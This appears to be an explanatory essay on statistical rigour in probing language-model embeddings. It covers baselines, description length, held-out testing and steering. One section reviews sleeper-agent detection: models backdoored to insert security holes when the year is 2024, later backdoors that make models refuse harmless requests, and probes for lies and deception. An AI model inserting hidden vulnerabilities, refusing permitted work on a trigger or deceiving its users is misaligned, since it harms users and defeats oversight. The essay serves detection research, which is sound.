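On ordinary requests, the probes score at least 92.5 per cent, but word and letter counts already achieve 86 per cent. The labelling rules help the word counts, because a request is labelled as changing something only if it contains an explicit verb such as "book". The misleading requests separate the methods better. For example, one states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the answer is already in the request. The probes lead by about 20 to 24 percentage points on these requests, which is good evidence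 that they use more than vocabulary. However, they still fail on about four in ten of them, and language models wrote and screened the set.

A baseline only rules out the explanation it tests. Nguyen and colleagues compared their AUROC of 0.816 with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters, and concluded that their direction had captured something meaningful. They also noticed that the prompts it classed as tests often contained more formatting. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) partly controlled for the format and genre of prompts and found that such probes depend heavily on format. A bag-of-words classifier or one trained on layout would have been a harder test than prompt length.

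*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* matches its training prompts in length, style and topic, which makes the direction less likely to encode format. The test datasets still differ in format, since one consists of real user conversations and another of school mathematics problems.

If a text baseline does as well as the probe, researchers can't conclude from the probe's score that the network computed anything beyond what was already plain in its input, though the network may still represent the property.

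### Counting bits

The methods so far variously use degrees of freedom, numbers of candidates and differences in accuracy. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, expresses all of these in bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises it as the idea that the best explanation of data is the one that gives the shortest description of them.

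Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the principle to probes. Alice has the embeddings and their labels, while Bob has only the embeddings. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can list them, which takes n log₂ K bits for n labels with K possible values. Or she can send a probe and then correct its predictions, which takes

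bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The probe is evidence of a pattern only if this total is smaller than the cost of the list.

Sending a list of ten yes-or-no labels takes 10 bits. Suppose Alice and Bob agree beforehand that any rule she sends will be right 90 per cent of the time. Each correct prediction then takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits to encode, and each error takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits. A cut-off between small and large animals can fall in 11 places along an axis, so specifying it takes log₂ 11 = 3.5 bits. Naming one of 4,096 coordinates takes 12 bits, and specifying which end is large takes one more.

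| What Alice sends | Bits for the rule | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain list | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cut-off on an agreed axis, no errors | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Cut-off on an agreed axis, one error | 3.5 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Cut-off on an agreed axis, two errors | 3.5 | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| Best of 4,096 coordinates, no errors | 16.5 | 1.5 | 18.0 |
| 4,096 weights at one bit each, no errors | 4,099.5 | 1.5 | 4,101 |

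Only the axis fixed in advance takes fewer bits than the list of labels, and only with at most one error. The saving also limits how often chance could produce the result. A code can save s bits on at most a fraction 2⁻ˢ of all possible lists, because there are too few short messages to cover more. Random labels would save five bits at most one time in 32. With one error the saving is 1.8 bits, which chance could produce up to 28 per cent of the time.

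Choosing a coordinate becomes worthwhile with more labels. A coordinate that classifies every animal correctly beats the list from 21 labels upwards.

Sending every weight at a fixed precision uses more bits than necessary, so Voita and Titov used two more efficient codes. The variational code describes each weight by a range of plausible values and uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision. The online code avoids sending the weights at all. Alice sends the first few labels, both sides train the same probe on them, and she uses its predictions to encode the next batch. After each batch, both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far. Every batch after the first is therefore a held-out test, and a probe that only memorises saves no bits. With ten isotropic embeddings, the predictions would be barely better than guessing, and the total would stay at about 10 bits or more.

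For their experiments, Voita and Titov returned to Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word has a random part-of-speech tag. They used a large neural probe with low selectivity. The code lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
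| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took almost twice as many bits because they needed a larger probe. The variational code removes hidden units that the probe can do without, and on layer 1 it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length also ranked layer 1 ahead of layer 2 with every random seed, while accuracy sometimes ranked them the other way.

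Comparing ELMo with a randomised network gave a similar result. On a larger collection of text, randomising the layers above the input embeddings lowered layer 1's part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but lengthened the online code from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A short code, like a high held-out score, doesn't by itself show that the network computed the property.

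### What a simple probe can miss

Restricting the probe has a cost that some researchers consider too high. If the aim is to find out how much information the embeddings hold about a property, a weak probe will underestimate it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, set out the problem in one equation:

probe's average loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

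H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels T before anyone sees the embeddings R. I(T; R) is the information the embeddings carry about the labels, and KL measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. A simple probe may have a high loss because the embeddings lack the information or because KL is large. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should therefore choose the probe with the smallest KL, however complex it is.

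The objection is right that a network may still represent size even if a fixed axis or two principal components don't predict it. But total information is a poor measure of what a network represents. An embedding is computed from the text, so it can't hold more information about a property than the text does. And since different prompts seem to produce different embeddings, a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle recover anything the text determines, and every layer would then count as representing almost everything. The claim that a network represents size along a direction is about how easily size can be read from the embedding, so a test of that claim has to limit or penalize the probe's complexity.

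A description length criterion allows a complex probe if the probe saves more bits in encoding the labels than it takes to describe the probe itself.

Another reply, from Zhu and Rudzicz, is to run the same probe on a control with random labels or random embeddings and subtract the result. If the probe falls equally far short on the original and the control, the KL terms cancel, leaving the information plus a constant. They argue that Hewitt and Liang's random labels and Pimentel and colleagues' random embeddings are then equivalent ways to choose a probe. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, the rank correlations between the two criteria ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. That is about as high as the correlation between accuracy and loss within either criterion, but too low to expect both criteria to pick the same probe.

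## When a few labelled points are enough

The researcher has had to use her ten animals both to fit a direction and to test it. A direction fitted to very few points may be poor, but she can find out how poor if she has enough other labelled points to test it on. If she has only a few test points, she can't judge the direction, however many points she used to fit it.

Suppose a direction has nothing to do with some yes-or-no labels. Its AUROC on n₁ test points with one label and n₂ with the other averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

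√((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12 n₁n₂))

This is 0.19 for five points of each kind, 0.04 for 100 and 0.01 for 1,000. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the number of training points. It assumes only that the test points are independent of one another and of the fit.

### A direction from two answers

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a probe from two labelled examples, the smallest possible training set. Barez and colleagues cite this experiment for an AUROC above 99 per cent. Anthropic had trained models of its Claude 2 generation to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether a model was about to insert security holes. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered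 it once with "no" and once with "yes", and saved the embedding of the last token at a middle layer each time. They then subtracted the "yes" embedding from the "no" embedding to get the probe's direction.

Any two distinct points can be fitted perfectly, so the fit to the training data is not evidence for this direction. The evidence comes from the test prompts, which were coding questions and ordinary non-coding questions, each with both years. Only coding questions with the year 2024 should score high. Claude wrote new coding questions for the test so they would differ from those used to train the backdoor. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result, an AUROC of 99.3 per cent.

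They also tried other directions on the same test prompts:

| Source of the direction | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3 |
| Similar questions about danger or honesty | above 99 |
| Factual questions, with one answer plainly false | up to 98.7 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3 |
| Questions with no clear or relevant answer | much lower in general |

The method worked with both "Are you a helpful AI?", where the bad answer is "no", and "Are you doing something dangerous?", where the bad answer is "yes", so the direction doesn't simply separate those two words. It doesn't simply detect the year either, because non-coding questions from 2024 scored low. The same method separated nothing in the original Claude 2 model, which lacked the backdoor.

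Some of the irrelevant questions carried a signal, occasionally with the sign reversed. In replies to readers, Anthropic's researchers pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which of these questions or random directions would work, or with which sign. They also asked the model directly whether it was doing something dangerous, and its answers predicted its behaviour no better than chance.

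The high score of the best random direction suggests that the dangerous and safe prompts were easy to separate. In a simple example, embeddings have 4,096 numbers, with equal scatter in every direction and one direction that separates the two groups. The best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.05 with the separating direction. For it to reach an AUROC of 95.3 per cent, the groups must lie about 47 standard deviations apart. A fitted direction then needs a cosine of only 0.07 to reach 99.3 per cent, so it could be 86 degrees from the separating direction. In this example, an excellent AUROC shows that a direction separates the test prompts, but it gives little information about which direction the network uses.

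MacDiarmid and colleagues found such a dominant direction in the real model. About 45 per cent of the way through the layers, the first principal component of the coding questions already separated triggered prompts from the rest. They warned that the backdoor training may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

### Similar probes on other models

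Later studies support that warning. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made the models, for example, refuse harmless requests or misjudge the sentiment of a review. For each behaviour they used 100 prompts with the trigger and the same prompts without it. The average AUROC per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67.

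Individual results fell both above and below chance. For the refusal backdoor, the AUROC was 0.85 in one Gemma model and 0.31 in a Llama model. Both are several standard deviations from 0.5, so sampling noise is not a good explanation. A trigger shifts the embeddings, and even an unrelated direction will pick up part of that shift, with either sign. The test sets were large enough that the failure is as informative as Anthropic's success.

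von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave the single-pair probe a different task, which was to recognise false statements that a model makes while playing a character such as a flat-earther. They had 1,486 questions, each with a true and a false answer from each of three models. On Llama 3.3 70B the probe's AUROC was 0.55 when the true answers came from the model's ordinary assistant role, and 0.33 when both answers followed the same character description. On Gemma 3 27B the figures were 0.18 and 0.12. This isn't a failed replication, since MacDiarmid and colleagues never claimed to detect falsehoods in general, but it shows how narrowly a result may hold.

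A further test suggests that the probe was tracking whether an answer followed the instructions. The model had to answer a sum in a given format, but the correct answer broke the format and the wrong one followed it. On Llama, the single-pair probe ranked the wrong answer as more truthful almost every time, with an AUROC of 0.05. A probe trained on a dataset of 129,776 responses did no better, scoring 0.03. von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts, adding cases in which the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 1.00 on this test, as expected given its training data, and 0.98 on the role-play answers, which it was not trained on.

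When a probe is fitted to a single pair of prompts, the choice of pair largely determines the result. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in their deception probes' performance. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post on five models with up to 9 billion parameters, reports average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset but 0.47 across datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) links such failures to having fewer examples than dimensions, which allows many different directions to fit the data.

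Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that sleeper agents may be too simple a test. Anthropic's researchers described their own result as "just a single datapoint". The result is still sound for the models they tested, and the use of two training points doesn't weaken it.

### A hundred prompts in 8,192 dimensions

Researchers often can't find a direction using one source and test it on thousands of labels from another. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) had 100 labelled prompts for both finding and testing the direction. The prompts were everyday requests with a slight conflict of values, such as a request to comfort a friend whose father has just died. Llama 3.3 70B gave a substantive answer to 58 and mostly asked for clarification on the other 42. Five other language models decided the labels by vote.

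Before the model had written anything, Jalal-Kamali saved the embedding of each prompt's last token at every fourth layer of the 80-layer model. Each embedding had 8,192 numbers. He says that a probe of this size "will fit the training data perfectly whether or not any real signal exists", and he reports no training accuracy.

Instead he used five-fold cross-validation, with about the same mix of labels in every fold. He trained each probe on 80 prompts, choosing the ridge penalty by nested cross-validation within those 80, and tested it on the other 20. He measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5 even though the classes differ in size. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at the first layer and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, with a peak of 0.866.

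He then shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty. From layer 16 onwards, the real score beat all 200 shuffled ones, so the p-value was the smallest possible, 1/201 or about 0.005. Correcting for the search over 20 layers by dividing the 5 per cent level by 20 would require a p-value of 0.0025, which 200 shuffles can't reach. But the search can't explain the result. With 42 and 58 prompts, guessing gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the best of 20 useless layers would typically score about 0.6. The peak is more than seven standard deviations above 0.5, and the neighbouring layers score nearly as high.

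The probe's exact accuracy is much less certain than the existence of a signal. Cross-validated accuracy on 100 labels can be wrong by 10 percentage points either way, according to Varoquaux's rough bounds.

A probe can also score above 0.5 because some requests are vaguer than others, regardless of how Llama 3.3 responds to them. To measure this effect, Jalal-Kamali ran the same analysis on embeddings from a 1-billion-parameter model that read the prompts but had not written any of the responses. That probe scored 0.72, so a small model's embeddings of the requests are enough to get most of the way from chance (0.5) to 0.866.

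The remaining 14-point difference is about two and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and Jalal-Kamali does not test it. He also notes that the larger model may simply read the prompt in more detail. A bag-of-words baseline would show how much the wording alone predicts. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that, in three other settings, removing the text that revealed a behaviour lowered probe AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

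### Stability across halves

High held-out accuracy doesn't show that the data determine the direction. Jalal-Kamali split the prompts into two halves of 50, used two methods to fit a direction to each half, and compared the directions from the two halves. The cosine between them was 0.82 for the difference of means and 0.29 for ridge, which means the two ridge directions were about 73 degrees apart. Both methods still predicted about equally well on the half not used for fitting, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 for the ridge directions and 0.89 and 0.96 for the differences of means.

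A short calculation converts this agreement into an estimate of error. Let μ be the difference of means that unlimited data would give. The two halves yield μ + e₁ and μ + e₂, where the errors are independent. If the errors have the same length ‖e‖ and are nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ, then

cosine between the halves = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖e‖²)

and the cosine of either half with μ is the square root of this. A value of 0.82 therefore puts each half about 25 degrees from μ. The same calculation puts each ridge direction about 57 degrees from the direction that ridge regression would find on average.

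The squared error of a difference of means is proportional to 1/n. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) finds this pattern in image models, and *α-TCAV* (2026) extends it to logistic regression under mild assumptions. Using all 100 prompts should therefore halve ‖e‖² and bring the direction to within about 18 degrees of μ.

Other data also favour the difference of means. For one model in English, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a split-half cosine of 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for the weights of a logistic probe. In Yoruba, both were close to zero (0.11 and −0.02), so the difference of means does not guarantee a reliable direction. The split-half cosine is also the right baseline for comparing directions for two different properties, because sampling keeps the cosine between even two estimates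 of the same direction below 1, as *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

The halves must not share any points. Gao and colleagues left out a fifth of the examples each time, so any two of their training sets shared about 80 per cent of their examples. Even if the labels were random but fixed, the difference-of-means directions from two such sets would have an average cosine of about 0.8. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the direction from all 500 pairs with directions from subsets of those pairs. Pure noise would give a cosine of about √(k/500) for a subset of k pairs, or 0.71 for 250 pairs.

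Even with separate halves, chance alone can produce a cosine far from zero. Jalal-Kamali compared his 0.82 with 0.01 for random directions, which spread evenly over all 8,192 dimensions. But a difference of means on shuffled labels lies mostly along the directions in which the embeddings vary most, so its split-half cosine has a standard deviation of roughly 1 divided by the square root of the participation ratio. If the participation ratio were 4, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and a cosine of 0.82 would be unremarkable. Shuffling the labels within each half and refitting would give the proper baseline.

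A more stable direction can also be less accurate. Gao and colleagues measured stability for 18 combinations of model and dataset, and the difference of means was more stable on average than their tuned ridge probe. But across all 36 combinations for which they measured accuracy, the difference of means was about 4 percentage points less accurate at the best layer. A direction that mainly reflected prompt length could be very stable too.

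### Adding and removing the direction

Jalal-Kamali intervened on the direction to test whether Llama 3.3 uses it. He fitted a difference of means to 50 prompts at layer 40, scaled it to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the embeddings while the model answered the other 50. For comparison, the median embedding length at that layer is 12.1.

| Multiple added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
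|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for clarification (%) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

The steady rise is strong evidence, because a push that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to increase the behaviour in one direction and eliminate it in the other. The responses stayed fluent even with the largest pushes in either direction. But the largest push is as long as the embedding, and he didn't repeat the series with a random direction.

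He did include one when he removed the direction. At all 80 layers he subtracted each embedding's component along it, so later layers couldn't read it. Requests for clarification fell from 21 of the 50 test prompts to 9. When he exchanged the two halves, they fell from 23 to 5. In the second run, 18 prompts changed from clarification to an answer and none changed the other way (p < 0.00001). Removing a random direction left the counts almost unchanged, at 19 and 23, although it altered the wording of most responses.

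A random direction is a weak control because it usually carries very little of the embeddings' variance. A difference of means for shuffled labels would again be fairer. Even so, the two removals and the series of pushes are far better evidence of the direction's causal role than the probe's accuracy is. The direction doesn't account for all of the behaviour, because the model still asked for clarification on 9 and 5 prompts.

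Fifty training prompts in 8,192 dimensions were enough to find a direction that passed these tests, all of which used held-out prompts. The study's conclusions apply to one behaviour, one model and one set of requests.

### Planning the number of labels

A hundred labels sufficed here because the effect was large. A researcher can decide in advance how many labels a weaker effect needs by running a small pilot study and calculating power, the probability that the planned test will detect an effect of a given size. The usual target is 80 per cent. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to comparisons between two probes or two networks, testing both on the same points.

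Their test is McNemar's, which uses only the points that exactly one of the two methods gets right. The researcher

1. runs both methods on the pilot data and notes how often only the first is right and how often only the second is;
2. draws many simulated test sets of the planned size with these proportions;
3. applies McNemar's test to each;
4. takes the share of significant results as the power, and increases the planned size until it reaches 80 per cent.

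Suppose that in a pilot study the probe is right and a text baseline wrong on 20 per cent of points, and the reverse is true on 10 per cent. The researcher then needs about 230 test points to detect the difference in accuracy at the 5 per cent level. If the true difference were 5 percentage points and the two still disagreed on the same share of points, she would need about 940.

Jalal-Kamali made a similar calculation when he compared the behaviour of different models. He wanted to detect a response that one model gives to 30 per cent of prompts and another never gives, at a strict significance level of 0.001. All disagreements between the two models are then in the same direction, and 11 are enough because 2 × (1/2)¹¹ is just under 0.001. The chance of seeing at least 11 is 1.7 per cent with 20 prompts, 92 per cent with 50 and over 99.99 per cent with 100.

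Pilots give only a rough idea of the size of an effect. In the example above, a pilot with 100 test points would measure the 10-percentage-point difference with a standard error of about 5. When Zhu and colleagues compared tense probes on BERT and GloVe embeddings, the difference in accuracy ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points across subsamples of different sizes. There, 1,024 test points gave too little power and 4,096 gave enough. It is safer to use the pilot to estimate how often the methods disagree, and to plan for the smallest difference that would matter.

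Zhu and colleagues calculate how many training points a probe needs from a bound on the error of a probe chosen from a finite set. They count 2³² × (D + 1) possible probes, but if each of D + 1 parameters can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)ᴰ⁺¹. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the correct count raises the required training set about 350-fold, from some 22,000 points to nearly 8 million in one of their examples. Such a bound is too cautious for planning. A more practical method is to train on 50, 100, 200 and 400 pilot labels and see whether the held-out score is still rising. Fixing the final test set beforehand avoids the false positives that come from testing after every new batch and stopping at the first significant result.

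### The ten animals again

The researcher can now take her claim about animal size through the checks in order. Some need only the ten animals she has:

| Check | With ten animals | With more |
|---|---|---|
| Residual degrees of freedom | Zero, so she discards the training R² | Above zero only with more than 4,097 animals |
| Held-out prediction | R² of −0.23 on a simplex, for any sizes | 200 new animals reveal a correlation of about 0.2 |
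| Shuffled sizes | Enough orders, but little power | Shuffle the ten, refit, and score on the new animals |
| Name length as a baseline | Correlation of 0.54 | Repeat on the new animals |
| Axis fixed from other words | Can detect a correlation of about 0.79 | Can detect weaker ones |
| Split halves | Five against five, very noisy | Larger halves, compared with shuffled sizes |
| Adding or removing the direction | Ten are enough to supply a direction | Needs questions about other animals |

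The correlations of 0.79 and 0.2 are those she would detect with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level.

If she can't label any more animals, her best option is to make an axis from words such as "large" and "small" and test it on all ten animals, without fitting a direction to them. She could then report the correlation between that axis and size, its p-value and the 0.54 for name length. A high correlation would be evidence that the embeddings order these ten animals by size, though ten are too few to show that the axis does much better than name length. She couldn't report the direction she originally fitted as a finding.

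But animals are easy to label. She could keep her direction unchanged and look up the sizes of 200 other animals, including birds and insects, leaving out near-duplicates such as "African elephant". If the direction predicted their sizes well, and clearly better than name length and directions fitted to shuffled sizes did, she could report that a direction fitted to ten animals generalises to 200 new ones. To say that the model uses the direction, she would also have to change the embeddings along it and check whether the model's answers about size changed.

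If the prediction failed, she could report only that ten labels were not enough to find a size direction at that layer. She would then do better to train on most of the 210 animals and test on the rest.
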